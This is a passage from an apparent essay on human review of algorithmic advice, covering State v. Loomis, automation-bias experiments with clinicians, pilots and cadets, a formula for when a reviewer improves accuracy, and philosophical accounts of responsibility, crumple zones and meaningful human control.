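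Most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The EU adopted it on 29 June, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until December 2027, an applicant whom a bank refuses because of a low credit score has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

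### *State v. Loomis* and the judge's freedom to disagree

American courts had to consider advisory scores before most of these laws existed. In 2013 police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses a person's criminal record and answers to questions to estimate their risk of reoffending. The scores put Loomis at high risk. The judge mentioned them when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

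Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. The company kept its formula secret, so he couldn't check how it weighed his answers. COMPAS also compared him with a group, although he was entitled to a sentence based on his own case. It took his sex into account as well.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal in July 2016, reasoning that the score was one piece of information among many and that a judge could disagree with it. Loomis could also check most of the answers that went into the score and argue that it was wrong. But the court barred judges from using the scores to determine whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in a sentence. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing COMPAS scores must warn them, among other things, that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups,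 and that some studies have questioned whether they rate minority offenders too high.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. A 2017 note in the *Harvard Law Review* argued that the warnings probably wouldn't make judges more sceptical. The warnings call for caution but don't specify how far to discount the score, and a judge can't work that out if the formula is secret. By the ICO's criteria, such a judge has the authority a reviewer needs, but not the understanding of the system.

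The requirement of independent reasons is also a problem because the judge needed the score only if the other reasons weren't enough to support six years in prison, and in that case the score was determinative, which the court had forbidden. The court did name uses where the score could properly make a difference, such as sending a low-risk offender to treatment instead of prison or setting the conditions of probation. But Loomis went to prison after a judge had cited his high score in court. The judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without it, and no appeal court could test whether that was true.

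## How often do people reject wrong advice?

A person who can overrule a program improves its decisions only if the mistakes she catches outweigh the good advice she wrongly rejects. The laws that require or reward human review mostly do not address how often reviewers do either. Researchers have measured both, usually by giving people advice that is deliberately wrong some of the time.

### When does a human check improve accuracy?

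Take a yes-or-no choice, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, so that rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one. Let *p* be the probability that the system is right, *d* the share of its errors that the person catches, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly rejects. The final decision is right if the system is right and she accepts its answer, or if the system is wrong and she rejects it:

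joint accuracy = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*d*

If the system is right 90 per cent of the time, it produces nine correct outputs for every error, so her check helps only if *d* is more than nine times *f*. Suppose she catches 40 per cent of the errors. If she also rejects 5 per cent of the correct outputs, joint accuracy is 89.5 per cent, slightly worse than the system alone. If she rejects only 2 per cent of them, joint accuracy is 92.2 per cent.

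The more accurate a system is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. If a system is right 99 per cent of the time, a reviewer who catches every error still lowers overall accuracy if she rejects more than about 1 per cent of the correct outputs.

Accuracy gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, but one is often more harmful than the other. Suppose that attacking a wrong target is 20 times as harmful as missing a right one. With *p* at 0.9, an officer's check then reduces the total harm as long as *d* is more than 0.45 times *f*. The check may be worthwhile even if he rejects many right targets, because he also stops a few attacks on civilians.

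### The earlier experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports one of the best-known early experiments on automation bias. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, following a moving target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them how to respond. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

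Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students who had only the gauges and map. Those with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, so they rejected only about a third of the bad advice, although they could have seen it was wrong by checking the instruments.

In a study by Skitka and colleagues, students with an aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, and students without one to about 84. A student who had obeyed the aid every time would have got 88 right, so checking its advice made almost no difference. Skitka and colleagues wrote that people without an aid outperformed those with one, but this was true only of events that the aid got wrong.

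The students followed the aid even though they underestimated it. They thought it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors. The missed events also point to a risk in expecting any system to raise the alarm, as some American staff reportedly expected Maven to do before the strike on the school in Minab.

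Many radiologists also followed wrong advice in a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, so the problem isn't limited to students working for course credit, who have little reason to be careful. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. They saw a suggested rating with each scan and believed it came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

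| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Overall, for 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70 per cent, so only the very experienced group did better by using their own judgement, and only slightly. The figures compare scans with right suggestions to scans with wrong ones, so they don't show how many of the same mistakes the radiologists would have made without the suggestions.

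Experience made an even bigger difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in brain arteries. On scans where the software had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave an all-clear in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the software. Very experienced readers gave 19 all-clears with or without the software. With so few readers, one or two careful individuals could account for much of the difference between the groups.

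Early evidence on military decisions comes mostly from civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds. After answering, participants usually saw advice that was said to come from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and was randomly right or wrong. They could then change their answer, and did so 23 per cent of the time. When the advice was said to come from AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew a little more, and 16 per cent for those who knew most.

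Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the machine. But the participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five when practising, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The 23 per cent also includes people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so it measures how easily advice changed their answers rather than how often they accepted bad advice.

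*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores vary), but worse by 0.23 than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together improved on both when people were better than the AI, but was worse than using the AI alone when the AI was better.

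Two tasks from one of those experiments illustrate this. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people using the AI 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people using the AI 69 per cent. Spotting fake reviews is a yes-or-no task, so the formula applies. If people rejected 30 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, they must also have rejected about 17 per cent of its correct ones to be right 69 per cent of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

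This weakens the case for human review as a permanent safeguard, because review works best while the software is still worse than the reviewer. However, an average over bird pictures and hotel reviews is weak evidence about any particular hospital, and the results varied widely between experiments.

### Doctors using language models

The newer trials mostly test doctors with language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model while they diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access to the model made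 little use of its better answers.

Doctors can also rely too much on a model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70 per cent of them chose to do so, NEJM Clinician reports. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3 per cent, while the group with clean recommendations scored 84.9 per cent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The loss was presumably about 28 points on the three cases with planted errors, since the other three had none.

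Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how often physicians accepted correct AI advice and how often they rejected wrong advice. They built CORA, an assistant that searches medical texts and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions about skin disease, then saw CORA's cited answers and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When they had been wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 64.3 per cent of the time. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6 per cent of the time.

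Physicians kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the questions in the first group may have been harder. The pattern is still worrying because a conscientious reader should check the sources.

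The published counts also allow a direct test of the formula. CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent. Its advice made the physicians much more accurate, but they reached only 82.6 per cent, less than if they had accepted everything. They ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases that CORA got wrong, so *d* was 34 per cent. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases that it got right, so *f* was about 10 per cent. At CORA's level of accuracy, their review would have improved on its answers only if *d* had been more than seven times *f*.

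People can also leave out good advice without explicitly rejecting it. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 American generalist physicians on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better treatment plans than those using conventional resources, but they often omitted valuable suggestions from the model and scored below many AI systems working alone. Their conversations with the model averaged only 1.8 exchanges. Adding the omitted suggestions to the physicians' plans would have produced better plans than either the physicians or the model wrote, so the physicians contributed something that the model lacked.

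In some trials, human review seems to have worked well. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists read lung samples with and without AI. The software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and only 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting its error. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists judged that 6.5 per cent of responses from AMIE, Google's medical language model, contained clinically significant hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements). Cardiologists who used the model usually noticed these, and made fewer errors overall than those who did not use it.

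One likely reason for the difference is the kind of error. Researchers who plant errors try to make them plausible, and those in the Pakistani trial planted them in half of the recommendations. Cardiologists often described AMIE's real hallucinations as mild, such as assuming a patient's sex, which a specialist can easily spot. The planted errors show what can happen when a system is persuasively wrong, but not how often that happens in ordinary use.

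### Cadets at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compares them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Among only the trials with wrong advice, and after adjustment for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality, changing their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing.

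The researchers think military education may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets had also averaged 77 per cent in the practice rounds, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but people who are good at a task may also differ in other ways. The cadets were not under fire, and a wrong answer had no consequences.

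Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of all trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than automation bias. That figure is probably too high, because they count people as following advice only if they changed their answer. A cadet who had already answered correctly and then saw advice that agreed apparently counts as having rejected it, since the number of trials, 516 for the cadets, is about what one would expect if it included every easy round with AI advice. The same method overstates how often people resisted wrong advice, because it counts someone who was wrong from the start and stayed wrong as having resisted.

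Rejecting correct information can be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgement instead. The US Navy's inquiry supports a narrower claim, that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending.

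### Drug alerts and risk scores in practice

Outside experiments, the best-documented problem is that people reject advice they should accept, which is the opposite of automation bias. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn that it interacts with another drug or that the patient is allergic to it. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of such alerts. Karen Nanji and colleagues later studied about 157,000 alerts in the United States. They found that doctors overrode 53 per cent, and they judged about half of the overrides they reviewed to be appropriate.

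A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. If only one alert in ten matters, a doctor who dismisses all of them unread makes the right decision nine times out of ten, but she also misses every dangerous drug combination the software flags. This habit is usually called alert fatigue, and its main cause is software that interrupts doctors too often with unimportant alerts.

Making alerts harder to override can also be dangerous. In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a near-compulsory warning against prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic. Doctors heeded it 57 per cent of the time, compared with about 14 per cent in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had to wait for treatment they needed. Doctors' power to override the ordinary alert had evidently protected some patients,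 although it had endangered others.

Judges also depart from risk scores. Virginia gives judges a score for how likely people convicted of certain nonviolent crimes are to reoffend, and recommends alternatives to prison for those at low risk. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low ones. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

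Age was part of the explanation. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so being young raises their risk score, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than the score suggests may fully accept the prediction that he is likely to reoffend and reject only the recommendation. Counting her decision as a failure to take good advice would be unfair, because her goal differs from the one the software was designed for. The accuracy formula works only where people agree on what a right answer is.

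### Which remedies work?

People can make an initial decision before they see the advice, as doctors did in the INSPIRE antibiotic trials. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that made people think before accepting an AI suggestion reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, which could make those designs harder to sell to hospitals.

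People can still accept wrong advice after deciding on their own answer first. Every physician in the CORA study answered alone before seeing CORA's answer, yet they gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). Seeing the advice second can also change people's confidence without changing their answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then saw the AI's output. When this changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

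Deciding first also takes time. A triage nurse who has to write down her own urgency level before seeing the program's must assess the patient fully, then review her decision. Deciding first makes most sense when the decision is serious and the software is mainly meant to improve accuracy rather than speed.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI worked together. *AI Consilium* also cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not undo the harm from systematically biased advice.

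The form of the explanation may matter more than whether there is one. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 difficult cases, with or without advice from GPT-4. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses helped much less. Radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis as their own answer 63 to 80 per cent of the time when it was first on the list, compared with 25 to 31 per cent when it was the only diagnosis offered.

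This is surprising, because a list of alternatives ought to encourage doubt, and the American rules on medical software long favoured lists over single answers. Perhaps a list that looks thorough makes its first entry more convincing. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning is uncertain, because the model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned that way. The advantage was no longer significant in an analysis limited to cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, although this also excluded many of the cases where the format could have mattered.

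**Displayed uncertainty.** Showing people how confident the AI was made no significant difference on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a more elaborate version with 72 physicians who had training in AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw how accurate ChatGPT generally is on medical tests, and a confidence percentage and traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

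Three other language models rated each recommendation to produce the traffic light. Physicians could therefore see which recommendations to check, which a reminder to be careful would not have shown them. But they also depended on four models instead of one. If all four make the same mistake, a green light will appear beside a wrong answer, and the CORA results suggest that people are much less likely to resist an answer that appears to be confirmed.

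**Training.** A second experiment in Skitka's report to NASA tested several simple remedies on 144 students. Students with ordinary instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong directives. Those who had learned about automation bias and the errors it causes followed 2.59. Telling students that they *must* verify every directive didn't help significantly (3.31), and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Adding a second person to watch the instruments made no difference. None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events the students missed.

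The result is discouraging for organisations that rely on a warning label or a second signature. It also suggests that training should cover specific errors, though even the best group followed more than 40% of the wrong directives. The Pakistani physicians had 20 hours of more general training, and the planted errors still misled them. That trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

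People may learn more from experiencing an automated aid's mistakes than from being told about them. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, people who had received wrong diagnoses from an aid during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though some still followed a later wrong diagnosis.

**Planted errors.** Airport security has long planted tests in screeners' ordinary work. The software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. This shows how many weapons each screener misses. It also makes weapons appear more often, which matters because people miss a larger share of the things they're looking for when those things are rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for tools missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained one,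 but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did.

Someone who reviews a very accurate AI system faces the same difficulty, which gets worse as the system improves. Planted errors should help, but they take up the reviewer's time and may make her reject sound advice more often because she expects a trap. They are also riskier in a hospital than at an airport, because a false recommendation in a real patient's record could lead to real treatment if the software failed to withdraw it. A hospital would do better to use invented patients or old cases.

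**Monitoring rejection rates.** Counting rejections is cheap, because the software already records them. Suppose a system is right 90 per cent of the time, and two reviewers each reject 5.8 per cent of its outputs:

| | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Share of all outputs rejected | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 40% | 2% | 5.8% | 92.2% |
| Reviewer B | 4% | 6% | 5.8% | 85.0% |

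Reviewer A improves the system and reviewer B makes it much worse, but a manager who sees only the rejection rate can't tell them apart. If the manager sets a minimum rate, reviewers can meet it by rejecting outputs at random. The rate is still useful as a warning. A reviewer who has rejected nothing in a thousand cases is probably not reviewing, unless the system is almost perfect, and a sudden fall in rejections may mean that staff have too little time. But to learn whether people reject the right outputs, an organisation has to know the right answers, either from planted errors or from later outcomes.

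### Does requiring human oversight protect bad systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the legal scholar Ben Green argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight that these policies expect of them. He argues that requiring human review gives agencies a false sense of security, so they adopt algorithms they would otherwise have considered too inaccurate, biased or inflexible for serious decisions. He adds that the requirement lets agencies avoid blame for the results.

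Suppose a welfare office wants to buy a program that wrongly flags many honest claimants as fraudsters. Lawyers and politicians would probably object if no one reviewed the flags, but they stop objecting when the office promises that a caseworker will check every one. If the caseworker catches only a few of the errors, claimants are worse off than if the office had never made the promise, because the promise got the program approved.

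One could reply that Green's evidence concerns badly designed oversight, and that organisations can design oversight better and measure the result. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that an overseer is effective if she has the power to change the outcome, understands enough about the situation, can control her own actions and has the right intentions. An organisation can influence most of these through its software, training and staffing. The experiments give this reply some support, since training about specific errors and the traffic light both reduced the damage from wrong advice, and the cardiologists caught most of AMIE's hallucinations.

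However, most of these improvements are partial, and none came from simply putting a person in charge. Green would keep human involvement, but he proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review. He and the defenders of oversight therefore disagree less than they first seem to, since anyone who believes that oversight can work should be willing to test it before relying on it. The requirement would have stopped few of the better medical systems, because their makers or users had already run trials.

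It would be much harder to meet in other fields, because rejecting advice often prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right. If a bank officer refuses a loan that the program recommended, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. If a military officer rejects a recommended target, the army may never find out whether the building was a command post. An organisation can count the errors that its reviewers let through, at least when someone investigates, but it can only guess how much good advice they rejected. It could test them on old cases with known answers, provided they had no more time than they have at work, which is about 20 seconds in some accounts of targeting.

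## Does the power to reject make a person morally responsible?

Suppose a program at a welfare office recommends stopping a man's housing benefit because he seems to have a job he never declared. A caseworker clicks "accept". The job belongs to another man with the same name, and by the time the office corrects the mistake, the first man has lost his flat. The caseworker could have clicked "reject". Many people would say that this makes her responsible, and their reasoning might go like this:

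1. A person is morally responsible for a harm if she had control over whether it happened and knew, or could have found out, what she was doing.
2. The caseworker had control because she could have rejected the recommendation.
3. She knew what she was approving, or could have found out.
4. So she is responsible for the harm.

Philosophers since Aristotle have treated control and knowledge as requirements for responsibility. The argument depends on the stronger claim that the two together are enough. This is plausible as long as being responsible doesn't always mean being to blame. A caseworker who spent an hour on the file and was fooled by a forged payslip should explain her decision and help to put it right, but she did nothing wrong. It is harder to say whether a caseworker whose approval was nominal had control and knowledge at all.

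### Could the caseworker have refused?

Suppose the office allows 40 seconds per case, ranks its staff by the number of cases they close, and requires a manager to confirm every rejection. If the manager always overturns the caseworker's rejections, she has no control over the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, call this a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which an organisation gives someone a duty without the authority to carry it out.

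The ranking is a weaker excuse. She may lose a bonus if she ranks low, but she could still have refused. If she would have lost her job for refusing, most people would blame her less without denying that she had a choice.

The time limit also leaves her able to click "reject", but it keeps her from finding out whether she should, so it affects her knowledge more than her control. She could even reject every case she had no time to check. That would be reasonable in a welfare office, where a rejection only means that the man keeps his benefit until someone looks again. It would be a bad policy for a doctor handling sepsis alerts, because some patients would die. People can therefore expect more of someone with the power to reject when doing nothing is fairly safe.

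Some philosophers doubt that responsibility requires the power to refuse. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt imagined a man who does something wrong for his own reasons, while someone else secretly stands ready to force him if he hesitates. The man couldn't have acted otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Similarly, suppose an officer who wants revenge approves an attack on a house that he knows is full of civilians, and because of a wrong setting, the weapon would have fired even if he had refused. Philosophers still argue about such cases, but if Frankfurt is right, responsibility depends mainly on whether the decision came from the person's own judgement, and a working "reject" button is only evidence about that.

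### Could she have known?

The employer's record would have shown the caseworker a different date of birth, but it takes four minutes to open. Not knowing is an excuse only if nobody could reasonably have expected her to find out. She had 40 seconds per case, so she couldn't have checked this record and all the others like it.

She may still have known that some of the recommendations she accepted were wrong. At that pace she handles 720 cases in an eight-hour day. If she accepts every recommendation and has heard that one in ten is wrong, she knows that she approves about 72 mistakes a day, though not which ones. The Israeli officers who described Lavender were in a similar position, if their disputed account is right. An officer couldn't have found out in 20 seconds that a particular man was harmless, but if he had heard that about a tenth of the names were wrong, he knew that some of the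 men were harmless.

Nominal approval therefore mostly moves responsibility to an earlier choice. We blame a drunk driver for a crash he was too drunk to avoid, because he chose to drink and then drive. In the same way, a caseworker who has approved cases at this pace for two years without objecting bears a lot of responsibility, while a colleague on her first morning bears very little. They are responsible for taking part in a careless procedure, not for deciding to evict this man. The power to reject makes someone responsible for a particular decision only if they had a fair chance to discover a reason to use it.

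### The responsibility gap

If the caseworker isn't responsible for the decision, perhaps nobody is. Andreas Matthias called this possibility a "responsibility gap" in 2004. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they can predict its behaviour. Matthias argued that if a machine keeps learning while in use, nobody can predict its behaviour well enough to be fairly blamed for it.

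Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous weapon that bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it would make choices they couldn't foresee, and the commander never ordered this attack. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

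Decision support avoids the responsibility gap if the person who approved the attack or the eviction had time to look and enough information to disagree. If the approval was nominal, the approver has much the same excuse as Sparrow's commander, and someone has to look again for who is responsible. That may never happen, because the approver is already on record as having made the decision.

Critics deny that the gap exists, or that technology creates it. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that a commander controls whether an autonomous weapon does harm, even if not how, because he decides whether to use it. Deborah Johnson argued that whether anyone is responsible for a technology depends on the arrangements people make around it, not on how complex it is. Daniel Tigard went further in 2021, claiming that our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with these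 systems.

The critics are convincing about the welfare office. Its managers chose the program and the 40 seconds, and they could easily have foreseen what would happen, so this is ordinary carelessness on their part. The critics' reply is less complete when a well-tested program fails in a way nobody could have foreseen, even though the reviewer took proper care. But perhaps nobody should take the blame for that. When a patient dies from a rare reaction to a properly tested drug, we call it an accident and blame nobody. A defender of the gap could answer that the program, unlike the drug, harmed someone on the basis of an assessment of him. That difference may explain why the man who lost his flat wants someone to answer to him, but it doesn't show that anyone is to blame.

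### Moral crumple zones

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, and so protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had a partial meltdown in 1979 after an indicator light misled them, and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, who lost control in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot suddenly disconnected, leaving them to fly the aircraft manually.

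A responsibility gap, which leaves nobody to blame, can occur together with a moral crumple zone, which directs blame at the wrong person. Once an office has disciplined its caseworker, it has less reason to ask who set the 40 seconds. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, expects the same in armed forces, writing that people in the loop will probably still count as the main moral decision-makers, even in processes where they have little real say. An official assurance that humans always make the final decision has the side effect of identifying them to the public as the people to blame.

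Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone doesn't excuse every operator. Someone who had an hour to check, saw a clear warning and ignored it is at fault. Anyone who applies the idea to a case has to show that the person could have done little to prevent the harm.

### Meaningful human control over an adviser

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for the "meaningful human control" that campaigners and diplomats had demanded for autonomous weapons. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

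When software only advises, the "system" has to include the software, the reviewer and the rules they work under. One way to test for tracking is to change a morally relevant fact and see whether the outcome changes. For example, would the man keep his benefit if the job belonged to someone else, or if he were caring for a dying child? The program may have no field for either fact, but a caseworker with the file open would notice both, so the office as a whole can meet the condition even though its software doesn't. The office fails the condition if the caseworker has 40 seconds and sees only a recommendation, because the caseworker then adds nothing to the software.

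The tracing condition is hard to meet in decision support because the necessary understanding may be split between people. The caseworker knows that losing the benefit can mean losing a home, but she doesn't know that the program matches people by name. Its designer knows about the name-matching but thinks the office will investigate before stopping any payment. Each understands only part of what went wrong, so neither meets the condition.

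An office could fix this by training the caseworker, or by giving one official the job of understanding both halves. In the second case, an official who never saw the man's file would meet the condition. An organisation can therefore use the two conditions to check whether anyone is in a position to answer for its decisions. That person may not be the one who clicked "accept", and the conditions don't determine how much blame anyone deserves.

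### Agency shared between people and software

Bode thinks the usual picture of a human using a tool is misleading. American and British military documents describe a hierarchy in which people give machines the tasks machines do best and keep the rest. She objects that this treats the strengths of each as fixed, although working with a machine changes how people think and creates new weaknesses, such as poor vigilance. She places agency, the capacity to make choices and act, in the interaction between person and machine. In the welfare office, the program determines which cases and facts the caseworker sees, and the caseworker decides what to do about them, so neither produces the decision alone.

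This distributed agency falls on a spectrum from mostly human to mostly machine. Bode wants armed forces to place their own practices on that spectrum and decide which ones are acceptable. She suggests that a large machine share may be less of a problem in processing data than in nominating targets. That ordering is questionable, because leaving something off a map can do as much harm as nominating the wrong target.

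Her account describes well how software can shape a decision that someone else formally makes, but it doesn't follow that the software shares the moral responsibility. A program can't explain itself to the evicted man, feel guilty or try harder next time. If half of the agency belonged to the program and half of the responsibility went with it, no one could be held responsible for that half. Bode avoids this conclusion by pointing out that a machine's capacities come from choices made by its designers and the people who label its data, and that institutions of justice need humans they can address.

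Those people can share the responsibility, as can the commanders and managers who set up the choice. The designer decided to match people by name. One manager set the confidence threshold for flagging someone, and another decided how long a caseworker gets for each case. Each of these decisions affected thousands of cases, while the caseworker's click affected one. The people who made them also had weeks to think them through.

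People can share responsibility for a harm without each being less responsible. If two men push a stranger off a bridge, each is responsible for the death, even if he supplied only half of the force. The manager's guilt therefore doesn't excuse a caseworker who noticed the wrong date of birth and clicked "accept" anyway. Only a caseworker's own lack of control or knowledge can excuse her.

### Douer and Meyer's measure

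Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have proposed a way to quantify a person's causal responsibility, meaning what she actually contributes to the outcome. They do not measure her role responsibility, meaning the duties she has to answer for.

Let Z be the action finally taken and Y the system's information, here simply its recommendation. H(Z), the entropy of Z, measures how uncertain an outsider is about the action before learning anything about the case. For two equally frequent actions it is 1 bit. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the outsider knows the recommendation. The person's share is the ratio of the two:

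responsibility = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Suppose the program recommends stopping the payment in half of the cases and continuing it in the other half. If a caseworker always accepts the recommendation, there is no uncertainty about her action once it is known, so she scores 0. If she rejects it at random in 10 per cent of cases, the remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. She still stops the payment in half of the cases, so H(Z) is 1 bit and her score is about 0.47.

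| What the caseworker does | Score |
|---|---|
| Always accepts | 0 |
| Departs from the advice at random in 1% of cases | 0.08 |
| Departs from the advice at random in 10% of cases | 0.47 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 |
| Always does the opposite of the advice | 0 |

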